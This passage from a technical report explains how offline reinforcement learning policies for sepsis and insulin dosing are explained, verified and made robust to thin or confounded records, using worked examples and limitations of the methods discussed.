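| Influential records | Change in the policy's estimated value after removing one past record | Which past cases does the evidence for the policy depend on? |
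| Counterfactual trajectory | A simulated course for a real past patient under the policy | What would have happened to this patient, according to a model? |
| Written rationale | Text from a language model | What clinical argument could support this treatment? |

### Shapley values

The best-known form of feature attribution uses Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing the proceeds of a game fairly among cooperating players. Here the players are the patient's measurements. A program reveals them one at a time and records how much each one changes the policy's output. The change depends on the order, so the program averages over all possible orders. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply the standard formula to policies:

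$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\big]$$

F is the set of all measurements, and C is the set revealed before measurement *i*. v(C) is the policy's output when only the measurements in C are known, for example its probability of raising the dose. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the measurements in C come before *i*.

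With two measurements, there are only two orders and the sum is easy to do by hand. Suppose a policy raises the dose whenever blood pressure is low, holds it otherwise, and never uses lactate. The hospital has 100 patients:

| | High lactate | Normal lactate |
|---|---|---|
| Low pressure | 40 | 10 |
| Normal pressure | 10 | 40 |

One patient has low pressure and high lactate, so the policy raises her dose. With neither measurement known, the probability of a raise is 0.5, because half the patients have low pressure. Her pressure alone makes it 1. Her lactate alone makes it 0.8, because 40 of the 50 patients with high lactate also have low pressure. The Shapley values are

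$$\phi_{\text{pressure}}=\tfrac12\big[(1-0.5)+(1-0.8)\big]=0.35$$

$$\phi_{\text{lactate}}=\tfrac12\big[(0.8-0.5)+(1-1)\big]=0.15$$

The credits add up to 0.5, the difference between knowing all of the patient's measurements and knowing none. The policy never uses lactate, but lactate still gets 30 per cent of the credit because it is a clue to the patient's blood pressure.

The program could instead fill in a missing measurement with a value from a random patient, ignoring the link between lactate and pressure. Knowing lactate alone would then leave the probability at 0.5, and the Shapley values would be 0.5 for pressure and 0 for lactate. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that both versions are legitimate, the random one for describing how a model behaves and the first for describing correlations in the data. Beechey and colleagues mainly use the first version because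 the random one can test the policy on impossible patients, such as one whose mean pressure is higher than her systolic pressure.

None of these calculations used any information about whether patients lived. Even if vasopressors killed every patient with low blood pressure, the Shapley values above would be the same. They show that low pressure led the policy to raise the dose, not that raising it helps. Likewise, in the New Zealand risk model described earlier, taking blood-pressure tablets has a Shapley value of plus 3 percentage points of risk compared with not taking them, but that doesn't mean the tablets cause heart disease. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that accounts for how the measurements affect one another in the real world, but it still divides up the model's output.

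Applying Shapley values to the policy's Q-values doesn't fix this, even though Q-values are meant to measure benefit. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by Beechey and colleagues, showed that the results explain the value estimate as a prediction and have no relation to how the policy behaves or performs. Their 2025 framework has a separate calculation for outcomes, which measures how much the expected reward would change if the policy lacked a measurement at this one decision. In their example, a self-driving car follows a road sign to the right at a junction where both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. The sign determines the turn but has a Shapley value of zero for the outcome. A blood-pressure reading could similarly determine a dose in a patient for whom either dose would work. But researchers would need to know what each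 dose does to find that out, and their estimates would come from the same confounded records as the policy.

A measurement with a Shapley value of zero can still contribute to the output, as *Null importance* (2026) points out. If revealing lactate raises the output by 0.2 when pressure is unknown and lowers it by 0.2 when pressure is known, the average is zero. Attribution methods also disagree with one another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that studies should report them.

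### The gap between the best two treatments

In the first example in this report, holding our patient's dose was worth 7.66 points and raising it was worth 6.78, a gap of 0.88. The gap is in units of reward, so a doctor needs to know how rewards are assigned to interpret it. Here it is about the reward for one four-hour block on the higher dose. If the gap were 0.01, a doctor with a good reason to raise the dose would have little cause to defer to the policy.

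The gap doesn't measure how reliable the two estimates are. Suppose the 80 per cent chance that she would be settled after holding the dose was estimated from ten past patients, eight of whom settled. If two of those eight had become strained instead, the gap would have been 0.09. A large gap can also come from an inflated estimate for a rarely used dose, so a doctor should see both the gap and the number of similar patients who received each treatment.

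Both Q-values also assume the best treatment at every later decision. A small gap therefore means that departing from the policy once lowers the expected return only slightly. A team that departs from it at all 18 decisions could lower the return much more.

### Which past patients an estimate depends on

An explanation can also concern the evidence for the whole policy. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, measure how much a policy's estimated value changes when they leave out one record:

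$$\tilde I_j=\frac{|\hat v_{-j}-\hat v|}{|\hat v|}$$

Here v̂ is the estimate from all the records and v̂₋ⱼ is the estimate without record *j*. For importance sampling, a record is a patient's whole stay. For fitted Q-evaluation, it is a single transition (one state, the treatment given, the reward and the next state). In the earlier example of six patients, weighted importance sampling gave a value of 80 if the sixth patient lived. Without that patient the estimate is zero, so their influence is 100 per cent.

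The team flags any transition with an influence above 5 per cent and asks a doctor whether it looks typical. Some problems can be detected without a doctor. If a flagged transition leads to a state in which no similar patient received the treatment the policy would choose next, the records can't be used to evaluate the policy.

The researchers tested the method on intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, using 6,863 transitions from 346 stays. The policy under evaluation recommended whatever doctors had most often done in the 50 most similar cases. The method flagged six transitions. One of them, with an influence of 29 per cent, showed a sharp drop in blood pressure that nobody treated. The patient was alert and producing normal amounts of urine, and the readings before and after were stable. An intensive-care doctor judged that the low reading was probably a measurement error or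 a harmless brief dip. In another transition, a patient deteriorated but treatment appeared only at the next time step, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the team corrected the two records, neither transition was influential any more.

Two mistakes among thousands of transitions had therefore distorted the estimate, and a doctor could recognise them from the charts. Confounding is harder to catch this way because it is spread over many patients. In the earlier example of 200 patients, the missing record of severity made withholding the drug from everyone look far safer than it was. Removing any one patient changes that policy's estimated value by less than 3 per cent, so the method would flag nobody. Gottesman and colleagues warn that an evaluation with no influential transitions could still fail in other ways. The flagged cases also depend on the evaluation method.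 On simulated cancer patients, three versions of importance sampling flagged different patients from the same data.

### What might have happened to one patient

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, start from a real patient's record and simulate how that patient would have fared under the new policy. An ordinary simulation would draw fresh luck for each patient. Theirs keeps the luck that the patient actually had, as far as the record reveals it. They assume that the next state is

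$$s'=\arg\max_j\,\big[\log P(j\mid s,a)+g_j\big]$$

where P(j | s, a) is the probability of state *j* after treatment *a*, and each *g* is a random number standing for luck. The program finds values of *g* that fit what happened, keeps them fixed, and changes the treatment.

Suppose a team raised our patient's dose and she became strained. In the earlier example, 50 of every 100 patients become strained after a raise and 20 after holding. Under Oberst and Sontag's assumption, holding the dose would have harmed nobody who did well on the higher one. So 30 of the 50 strained patients would have been settled if their dose had been held, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she is one of them.

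The same data also fit the assumption that a patient's luck under one dose is unrelated to her luck under the other. In that case, her chance of being settled after holding is 80 per cent, the same as anybody's. No data, even from a perfect randomised trial, can show which figure is right, because no patient receives both doses at the same moment. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge this and defend their assumption as more intuitive.

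They then tested whether counterfactual trajectories could expose a bad policy. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis under a nearly optimal doctor, and hid glucose and diabetes status from the program that learned the new policy. The new policy was worse than the doctor's, but weighted importance sampling and the average of the counterfactual trajectories both rated it better.

The individual trajectories were more useful. The model predicted that about 10 per cent of the patients, all of whom had died, would have lived under the policy. In one of these cases, the policy would have stopped all treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. In the simulator, patients go home once their vital signs are normal and treatment has stopped. The model's data did not include glucose, so it had learned that stopping treatment usually led to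 discharge.

A reviewer could find this error only because the patient's chart included the glucose readings that the model lacked. A chart review can sensibly start with surprising claims of lives saved, but it can't reveal a factor that nobody recorded.

### Written rationales

Language models can turn a treatment recommendation into a fluent paragraph. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses among fluids, a vasopressor, both, or neither. A reinforcement learning policy makes the first choice. Two other models, XGBoost and TabNet, estimate the probability of each treatment from the patient's measurements. If either model gives fluids or a vasopressor a probability above a set threshold, that treatment replaces the policy's choice.

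A language model writes the rationale after the treatment has been chosen. The program combines the patient's state with the chosen treatment, searches a database of expert text on sepsis for related passages, and adds them to the model's prompt. In one sample, the reason given for a vasopressor is persistently low blood pressure and high lactate, which suggest poor blood flow.

This is a reasonable argument for a vasopressor, but it may have nothing to do with why the system chose one. As Kumar and colleagues describe it, the prompt contains neither the Q-values nor any indication of which model made the final choice. The language model could write the same sentence whether the reinforcement learning policy or XGBoost chose the vasopressor.

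The team also trained an XGBoost model to predict treatments from the patient's state, and ethnicity was its sixth most important input, ahead of systolic blood pressure. If the XGBoost model in the final system works similarly, ethnicity may have affected some recommendations, though it appears in neither of the two published rationales.

The team calls the rationales clinically sound but reports no test of whether they reflect how the system chose the treatment. The article's 83 per cent accuracy figure is for the choice of treatment, not the rationales. The language model also ran at a reported temperature of 4.7, while typical settings are around 1 or lower. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, so at this setting the same patient could get different reasons on different runs.

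### Testing fidelity

The most direct way to test an explanation is to change the measurements listed as important and see whether the policy's recommendation changes. If the explanation cites lactate, for example, researchers can lower the lactate value in the patient's record and change nothing else. They should repeat this for many patients and compare the results with those from changing measurements the explanation omits. The changes have to be realistic, because the policy's response to an impossible patient proves little.

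Researchers should also test whether the language model can write an equally convincing rationale for a treatment the system didn't choose. For example, they could tell the model that the system chose fluids when it actually chose a vasopressor. If the model defends the fluids just as convincingly, its text shows that it can justify treatments but gives no information about this policy. Kumar and colleagues could run this test without changing their system.

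A copy of a policy should be tested before it is used to explain the policy. Tan and colleagues, who learned a reward from discharge summaries, trained random forests to predict their sepsis policy's doses. They then shuffled one measurement at a time among patients and recorded how much worse the forests' predictions became. The resulting ranking of measurements describes the policy only as far as the forests and the policy agree on patients outside the training data, especially on decisions where the policy departs from usual care.

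Sarpong and Commey's survey also covers sanity checks and retraining tests. In a common sanity check, researchers scramble the network's internal numbers, which should change the explanation. If the explanation stays much the same, it didn't depend on what the network had learned. In a retraining test, researchers remove a measurement and train the model again. This shows whether other measurements can replace it, not whether the original model used it.

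A test has to match the question the explanation answers. In the two-measurement example, changing lactate alone never changes the dose, so lactate's Shapley value of 0.15 would fail the first test, even though it correctly reflects that lactate helps predict the policy's dose. Passing every test would show only that an explanation is faithful to the policy. If the policy is harmful, a faithful explanation is useful mainly because it may help someone notice the harm.

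### Checking every path with COOL-MC

Formal verification proves statements about everything a system can do within a mathematical model, instead of examining one recommendation at a time. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies a verification tool to a neural network policy for sepsis. Its disease model is ICU-Sepsis, the test environment in which Alif and colleagues compared policies.

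COOL-MC starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's treatment, and adds every state that could follow. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. This leaves out states the policy can never reach and the consequences of treatments it would not choose. Because the policy determines the treatment in each state, only chance affects which state comes next. COOL-MC also attaches clinical labels to the states, such as "high organ-failure score" for those with scores in the top quarter. A program called a model checker then calculates the exact probability of any event the user specifies, such as surviving without ever having a high organ-failure score.

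A small example in Gross's article shows the calculation. In the first state, one treatment leads to survival in 30 per cent of cases and to a second state in the other 70 per cent. From the second state, 80 per cent survive. The probability of survival is

$$0.3+0.7\times0.8=0.86$$

The other treatment in the first state kills 60 per cent of patients and sends 40 per cent to the second state, so survival is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The model checker solves equations like these for all the states together. It doesn't sample simulated patients, so the answer has no sampling error.

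The table gives some of the sepsis results.

| Event in the model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Survival under the best possible policy | 87.5% |
| Survival under the worst possible policy | 63.3% |
| Survival under the trained policy | 87.5% |
| Trained policy: survival with no fluids or vasopressors at any point | 21.6% |
| Trained policy: maximum fluids without a vasopressor at some point | 54.1% |
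| Trained policy: maximum doses of both at some point | 10.3% |
| High organ-failure score at some point, under the policy that best avoids it | 44.3% |

The trained policy's perfect score is unsurprising, because Gross first trained it to copy an optimal policy that the model checker had computed. During further training, a safeguard replaced any choice that was not optimal. The policy could reach all 717 states, so COOL-MC did not reduce the number of states, but it cut the number of transitions from 112,821 to 35,045. This reduction could matter more in a model too large to build in full.

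Gross also used COOL-MC for a fidelity test of the kind described above. He disconnected one measurement at a time from the network and recalculated survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival the most. When he shuffled measurements between states instead, the same measurement was the most important in 93.4 per cent of states. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Alternatively, the network may use the previous dose to tell the 717 states apart, since it never encountered patients who fell between them. Either behaviour could fail on real patients, a risk that could not be seen from the perfect survival score.

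### Why the proof does not extend to patients

Even the worst possible policy in ICU-Sepsis has a survival rate of 63.3 per cent, because the environment assumes that rare treatments work like the average of the common ones. These results therefore depend heavily on the model. A model checker could produce an equally valid proof from a version in which rare treatments are always fatal.

Estimates for the common treatments can also be wrong, because they depend on how doctors chose treatments in the past. If a disease model were built from the 200 patients but left out severity, a model checker would correctly prove that withholding the drug from everyone gives a death rate of 18 per cent in the model, but 30 per cent of real patients would die.

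Each state represents a cluster of patients by their average measurements, so a proof that the policy always treats states with low blood pressure would not cover a patient whose own pressure is low but whose cluster has a normal average. The model also omits some harms. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which introduced the environment, warns that abrupt changes in vasopressor dose can disturb the heart rhythm, and that a policy that looks only at the current state may make many such changes. It also says that nobody should use the environment to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats this warning.

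Some findings about a policy apply to real patients even if the disease model is inaccurate. The model affects estimates of how often patients reach a state and what happens to them afterwards, but not which treatment the policy recommends for a given set of measurements. If COOL-MC finds a state in which the policy gives maximum fluids to someone whose lungs are already failing, the policy will do the same for a real patient with those measurements, and a doctor can reject it for that reason.

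## How can a policy be made to withstand thin or misleading data?

Doctors can reject a dangerous recommendation only after a program has learned to make it, so researchers have changed the training itself to make the policy less vulnerable to gaps and distortions in the records. Many of their methods use *pessimism*, which lowers the score of any treatment with little support in the data so that the policy avoids it. Others train the policy to do well even if the worst of several plausible estimates of a treatment's effects is correct.

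### Why a program favours rare treatments

Suppose patients have a 70 per cent chance of surviving on any of five doses of a drug. Doctors gave the usual dose to 400 patients and each of the other four doses to ten patients. The observed survival rate for the usual dose will be close to 70 per cent. The rates in the small groups will vary much more, and the highest of the four will average 84 per cent. A program that picks the dose with the highest observed rate will choose one of the rarely used doses at least 85 per cent of the time, although none of them is better than the usual dose.

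The Bellman equation takes a maximum at every decision, which favours estimates that are too high. An inflated value for one treatment at noon raises the values of the treatments at eight in the morning that lead to it. Neural networks make this worse because they produce a Q-value even for a treatment that nobody in that state received, and an offline program can't check that value by trying the treatment.

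### Staying close to the data

A support limit removes rare treatments from the choice:

$$\pi(s)=\arg\max_{a:\ \hat\mu(a\mid s)\ge\tau} Q(s,a)$$

Here μ̂ is the estimated share of similar patients to whom doctors gave treatment *a*, and τ is the smallest share allowed. The program applies the same limit inside the Bellman equation, so rare treatments can't inflate the values of earlier states either. A limit of 5 per cent would remove all four rare doses in the example, but it would also remove a rare dose that really was better. In small groups, a minimum number of patients is safer than a minimum share, because 5 per cent of 40 patients is only two people. BCQ, one of the algorithms that Alif and colleagues compared, is based on this kind of limit.

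Another approach allows any dose but charges for departing from practice. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* tries both BCQ and an algorithm of this second kind, TD3+BC, on insulin records from six people with type 1 diabetes. TD3+BC looks for the policy that maximises the average of

$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s))-\big(\pi(s)-a\big)^2$$

where *a* is the dose in the record and λ sets how much the estimated benefit counts. If the record shows 3 units, recommending 4 costs 1 point and recommending 5 costs 4 points. The study also caps the infusion rate at the highest one in its data. That excludes doses nobody received, but not a dose that was normal in one situation and unheard of in another.

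*Conservative Q-learning* lowers the Q-values that look suspiciously good. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the Q-values that minimise

$$\alpha\,E_s\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}-\sum_a\hat\mu(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\Big]+\tfrac12\,E\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2\Big]$$

The last, ordinary term makes the Q-values agree with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimising it pushes down the highest Q-values in each state. The subtracted sum pushes up the Q-values of the treatments that doctors gave. These two effects largely cancel for a common treatment with a high value, but a rare treatment with a high value is mostly pushed down. The number α sets the strength of both effects.

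In a simpler version of the method, the effect is easy to calculate. At each decision, the penalty lowers the policy's estimated value by

$$\alpha\sum_a\frac{\big(\pi(a\mid s)-\hat\mu(a\mid s)\big)^2}{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}$$

which is zero when the policy matches what doctors do, as *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes. For a policy that always gives the same treatment, the sum is 1/μ̂ − 1. Suppose again that doctors hold our patient's vasopressor dose in 60 per cent of cases, raise it in 30 per cent and lower it in 10 per cent. Always holding costs 0.67α, always raising costs 2.33α and always lowering costs 9α. If α is 0.1, the program will lower the dose only if that looks at least 0.83 points better than holding it.

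Kumar, Zhou and colleagues proved that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value. The more data there are, the smaller α can be. The guarantee covers the policy's average value in a state, so the Q-value of a single common treatment can still be too high. It also assumes that the records show what each treatment does, apart from sampling error.

### GLUCOSE: insulin after heart surgery

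*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) describes GLUCOSE, a system from Mount Sinai in New York built with conservative Q-learning. It recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day after heart surgery, when glucose often rises and too much insulin can push it dangerously low. The researchers trained GLUCOSE on 5,228 patients from a Boston hospital. It uses more than 70 variables, including the previous four hours of glucose readings, and recommends at most 10 units an hour.

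The team combined conservative Q-learning with a network that estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. The range can show that a dose with good average results sometimes causes a severe low. But the network learns that range from the same records, so it can't show a risk that doesn't appear in them.

The table gives the returns that the team estimated with fitted Q-evaluation, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

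| Test patients | Clinicians | GLUCOSE |
|---|---|---|
| 920 from the same hospital | −1.29 (−1.37 to −1.20) | 0.00 (−0.07 to 0.06) |
| 649 from other US hospitals | −1.02 (−1.16 to −0.89) | −0.63 (−0.74 to −0.52) |

GLUCOSE's advantage was 1.29 points in Boston but only 0.39 in the external database. Differences between hospitals may explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that the team trained 200 models and kept the one with the highest cautious score on the 920 Boston test patients. Picking the best of 200 noisy scores inflates the winning score, just as picking the best of four rare doses did. The team didn't use the external patients to choose the model, so the external result is more credible. However, the team excluded 4,838 other patients from that database, mostly because their insulin records were too unclear to use.

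The reward complicates both comparisons. GLUCOSE earns 0.2 points for each hour with glucose between 140 and 180 mg/dL, and the reward falls linearly outside that range, to −1 at 70 and at 220. The team counted anything from 70 to 180 as good control. A well-controlled patient with a glucose of 100 therefore scores −0.49, which is worse than the −0.10 for a patient who is out of range at 190. Clinicians who aimed for 110 would score badly even though the study counts that level as good control. The largest disagreements over dose occurred at a glucose of about 140, where clinicians gave around 6 units and GLUCOSE recommended fewer than 2.

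The team also asked two endocrinologists to review 20 patients, knowing how each day had gone, and write down the best dose for each hour. In the Boston patients, GLUCOSE's doses differed from theirs by 0.90 units on average and the treating clinicians' doses by 1.97. In the external patients, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. Senior intensive-care doctors, also with hindsight, came slightly closer than GLUCOSE, at 0.82 and 1.58 units, though the difference could be due to chance. Two other senior doctors, who didn't know the source of each set of doses, rated GLUCOSE at least as highly as the senior specialists for safety, effectiveness and acceptability.

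This is decent evidence that GLUCOSE gives sensible doses, at least for 20 patients. No patient received insulin on GLUCOSE's advice, so the study did not show that it matched or outperformed experienced clinicians at keeping blood sugar in a safe range, although Mount Sinai's *AI-Driven Model Supports Safer and More Precise Blood Sugar Management* states that it did. Desman and colleagues call for a silent trial and then a prospective clinical trial.

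### Planning for the worst plausible model

Conservative Q-learning subtracts a penalty from uncertain treatments. A *robust Markov decision process* gives each uncertain probability a range instead. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, set out this approach in 2005. Researchers collect every transition model they consider plausible into an *ambiguity set*, 𝒫, and look for the policy that does best under the worst model in the set:

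$$\max_\pi\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}\ E^{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

The rule still averages over chance variation in patients' outcomes. It guards only against uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes this approach as risk neutral but ambiguity averse.

Suppose treatment A has an estimated survival rate of 80 per cent, with a plausible range of 60 to 90, and treatment B has an estimated rate of 75 per cent, with a range of 72 to 78. The ordinary rule compares the estimates and picks A. The worst-case rule compares the lower ends of the ranges, 60 and 72, and picks B. If both estimates are right, choosing B results in five more deaths per 100 patients. If A's true survival rate is 60 per cent, choosing B saves at least 12 more patients per 100.

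Another cautious rule minimises regret, the most a choice could lose compared with the alternative. Choosing A could lose 18 points, if A turns out to be 60 and B 78. Choosing B could also lose 18, if B turns out to be 72 and A 90, so the two tie under this rule. The three rules give three different answers from the same numbers, so a hospital has to decide which kind of caution it wants.

For repeated decisions, the program puts the worst case into the Bellman equation:

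$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

In the first example in this report, holding the patient's dose was worth 7.66 points and raising it was worth 6.78. Suppose the 80 per cent chance that she would settle after holding came from ten patients, so that anything from 50 to 95 per cent is plausible, while the 50 per cent chance after raising came from 400 patients, with a range of 45 to 55. In the worst case, holding is worth 6.48 and raising is worth 6.58, so a program that compares worst cases raises the dose. Robustness favours the better-studied treatment, even when it isn't the gentler one.

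The result depends heavily on the ambiguity set. If A's lower limit were 73 instead of 60, the worst-case rule would choose A. Confidence intervals are a natural starting point, and *Robust Policies For Proactive ICU Transfers* (2020), a study of when to move patients to intensive care, notes that they are fairly easy to build into the set. It also warns about *rectangular* sets, which let every probability take its worst value independently of the others. These sets are convenient because the program can find the worst case separately for each state and treatment. But the estimates for 18 decisions are unlikely to all be at their worst at once, unless they have a shared cause, such as frailer patients.

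A set that links the probabilities through shared causes is less extreme than a rectangular one. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) tried both kinds in a small model of drug dosing, and the linked set gave less pessimistic policies. The best policy for the estimated probabilities was very sensitive to small errors in them.

Confidence intervals cover only sampling error. Zhao recommends basing the uncertainty set on changes that hospitals have observed or that clinicians find plausible, because a worst case that leaves out the change that occurs gives "false comfort". For example, allowing for a wide range of vasopressor effects does not protect a policy if a new ward records blood pressure differently.

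### Putting a limit on hidden confounding

Hidden confounding can mislead a policy even when every treatment is common. In the earlier example, the records of 200 patients omitted severity. Half the patients got the drug, so conservative Q-learning penalises both choices equally. Withholding the drug scores 64 − α and giving it scores 34 − α, so the program still withholds it from everyone.

A *sensitivity model* sets a limit on how strongly a missing factor, *u*, could have influenced doctors' choices. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, use a limit on the odds of treatment:

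$$\frac1\Gamma\ \le\ \frac{\mu(a\mid s,u)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(a\mid s,u)\big)}{\mu(a\mid s)\,/\,\big(1-\mu(a\mid s)\big)}\ \le\ \Gamma$$

If Γ (capital gamma) is 1, nothing hidden affected treatment. If it is 2, a hidden factor could at most double or halve the odds of treatment. In the 200 patients, those odds were 1 to 1 overall, 4 to 1 in severe cases and 1 to 4 in mild ones. Severity changed the odds by a factor of 4, so Γ is 4.

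Under the limit, a patient whose ordinary importance-sampling weight is *w* could have a true weight anywhere from 1 + (*w* − 1)/Γ to 1 + Γ(*w* − 1). Each of the 200 patients has an ordinary weight of 2, so when Γ is 4, their true weights could be anywhere from 1.25 to 5. The worst case is when the patients who died have the largest weights and the survivors have the smallest, and the best case is the reverse.

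| Γ allowed | Death rate if nobody gets the drug | Death rate if everybody does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 13–25% | 25–42% |
| 4 | 5–47% | 11–66% |
| True rate | 30% | 22.5% |

At a Γ of about 1.5, the ranges meet, and the records no longer show that withholding is safer. At a Γ of 4, the ranges contain the true rates but are too wide to show which choice is better.

Kallus and Zhou therefore compare each policy with a baseline, usually current care, and choose the one with the smallest worst-case loss relative to it. With a Γ of 4, the program keeps whichever baseline it is given. This is right if the baseline is to treat everyone, but if it is to treat nobody, 15 more of the 200 patients die. The method guarantees, apart from sampling error, that the new policy is no worse than the baseline if the real confounding is within the limit, but it can't show that the baseline is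 good.

*Kernel Conditional Moment Constraints for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023) criticises the earlier bounds as overly conservative. In the example, half the patients were treated, so the correct weights must average 2 in each group, but the worst case in the table was calculated without this condition. Adding it narrows the ranges at Γ = 4 to 11–45 per cent without the drug and 21–58 per cent with it. *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2023) develops the use of such bounds further.

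Kallus and Zhou tested their method on hormone therapy after the menopause. In an observational study, women on the therapy had 40 to 50 per cent less heart disease. A parallel randomised trial stopped its hormone arm early because heart disease was dangerously frequent. Kallus and Zhou trained policies on 48,458 women from the observational study and scored them on 13,594 from the trial, where hidden factors could not have influenced who got the therapy. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus 0.5 to 1.5 points if a woman was treated, an invented bonus to represent the therapy's other benefits.

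With a moderate bonus, policies from ordinary methods did worse than treating nobody, while the robust policy did better for some values of Γ. With a small bonus, the robust policy avoided harm by treating almost nobody. With a large bonus, it treated too few women and did worse than an ordinary policy. These results are unusually good evidence about confounding because the policies were tested against a real trial, but they aren't evidence about whom to treat because the bonus was invented.

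Nobody can estimate Γ from the records, because it concerns factors they leave out. Kallus and Zhou suggest omitting each recorded variable in turn and measuring how much the odds of treatment change. In the hormone data, most variables changed the odds by a factor of up to about 1.2, though age changed them more. A policy trained with a Γ of 1.14 stayed safe when confounding was as strong as 1.2, and lost little if it was weaker. This method is a reasonable guide if the missing factor is no more important than the recorded ones. In intensive care, what a doctor sees at the bedside but doesn't record may well be more important.

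### When every decision is confounded

Small amounts of confounding can build up over a long stay. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, show this with a treatment that does nothing. Suppose half of all patients will survive whatever happens, and doctors can partly tell which. At each decision they give the useless drug to 55 per cent of future survivors and 45 per cent of the others, which corresponds to a Γ of about 1.5 in the team's version of the model. Among patients who get the drug at all 18 decisions, survivors outnumber the others by

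$$1.5^{18/2}\approx 38\ \text{to}\ 1$$

Importance sampling would put survival under "always give the drug" at about 97 per cent, when the truth is 50.

The team therefore developed bounds for cases where hidden factors affect a single known decision. Their example is whether to give antibiotics when a patient with sepsis arrives, before staff start following standard protocols. They compared a policy that starts antibiotics immediately with one that doesn't, using Oberst and Sontag's sepsis simulator with at most five decisions per patient. The simulated confounding had a Γ of 5. The bounds showed that immediate antibiotics were better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, whereas a cruder method could show this only up to 1.75.

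They also simulated speech therapy for children with autism, with two treatment decisions. In one version, ordinary evaluation ranked the worse of two policies higher, and the bounds correctly showed that confounding with a Γ of 2 could explain its apparent advantage. In another, with no confounding in the data, the bounds confirmed that the better policy was better up to a Γ of 2.78, while the cruder method did so only up to 1.32.

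These results are encouraging for decisions like the first dose of antibiotics, but they don't apply to our patient's vasopressor, because a doctor's unrecorded impressions could affect all 18 decisions. Namkoong and colleagues also found that estimation became difficult beyond about ten steps, because too few patients had received the treatments under evaluation. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the odds limit to treatment without a fixed end, but someone still has to choose Γ.

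### Delphic offline reinforcement learning

Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, avoid choosing a single limit. They train several models, or "worlds", each with its own invented hidden factor. All the worlds fit the records, but they can disagree about what would happen under a new policy. The variance of their Q-values measures what the team calls *delphic* uncertainty, and the program subtracts it from the target in the Bellman equation:

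$$\text{new target}=\text{target}-\lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_w\big(Q_w(s,a)\big)$$

Here *w* runs over the worlds and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Unlike uncertainty from limited data, this kind does not shrink as records accumulate.

Two possible worlds fit the data from the 200 patients equally well, one without a hidden factor and one with hidden severity. Withholding the drug has a value of 64 in the first world and 40 in the second, with a variance of 144. Treating has a value of 34 in the first and 55 in the second, with a variance of 110. If the program starts from the ordinary values of 64 and 34, it will switch to treating only if λ is above about 0.9. The penalty works best when some treatments are much more ambiguous than others, but here both are ambiguous.

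In a sepsis simulation that hid whether patients had diabetes, delphic uncertainty was highest for vasopressors, the only treatment whose effects the hidden factor distorted. The method outperformed conservative Q-learning, BCQ and plain imitation of doctors, especially when confounding was strong.

The team then learned policies for fluids and vasopressors from the records of more than 33,000 real intensive-care stays. They hid some variables during training and restored them for a doubly robust evaluation, in which higher scores are better.

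| Hidden during training | Imitation | BCQ | Conservative Q-learning | Delphic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.4 | 62.6 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Surgical status | 64.3 | 62.2 | 67.4 | 66.8 |
| Age | 64.7 | 58.8 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
| Neurological diagnosis | 61.8 | 55.0 | 59.6 | 65.7 |
| All 14 variables | 59.6 | 54.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

Hiding all 14 variables lowered conservative Q-learning's score by 8.9 points and the delphic method's by 5.4. The delphic penalty therefore reduced the loss but did not eliminate it, and it helped little or not at all when the hidden variable mattered less. Blind comparisons of simulated patient histories by six clinicians also supported the method. The evaluation could correct only for variables that the team had hidden on purpose, so any that the hospital never recorded may have biased every score in the table.

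### Does pessimism only reproduce current practice?

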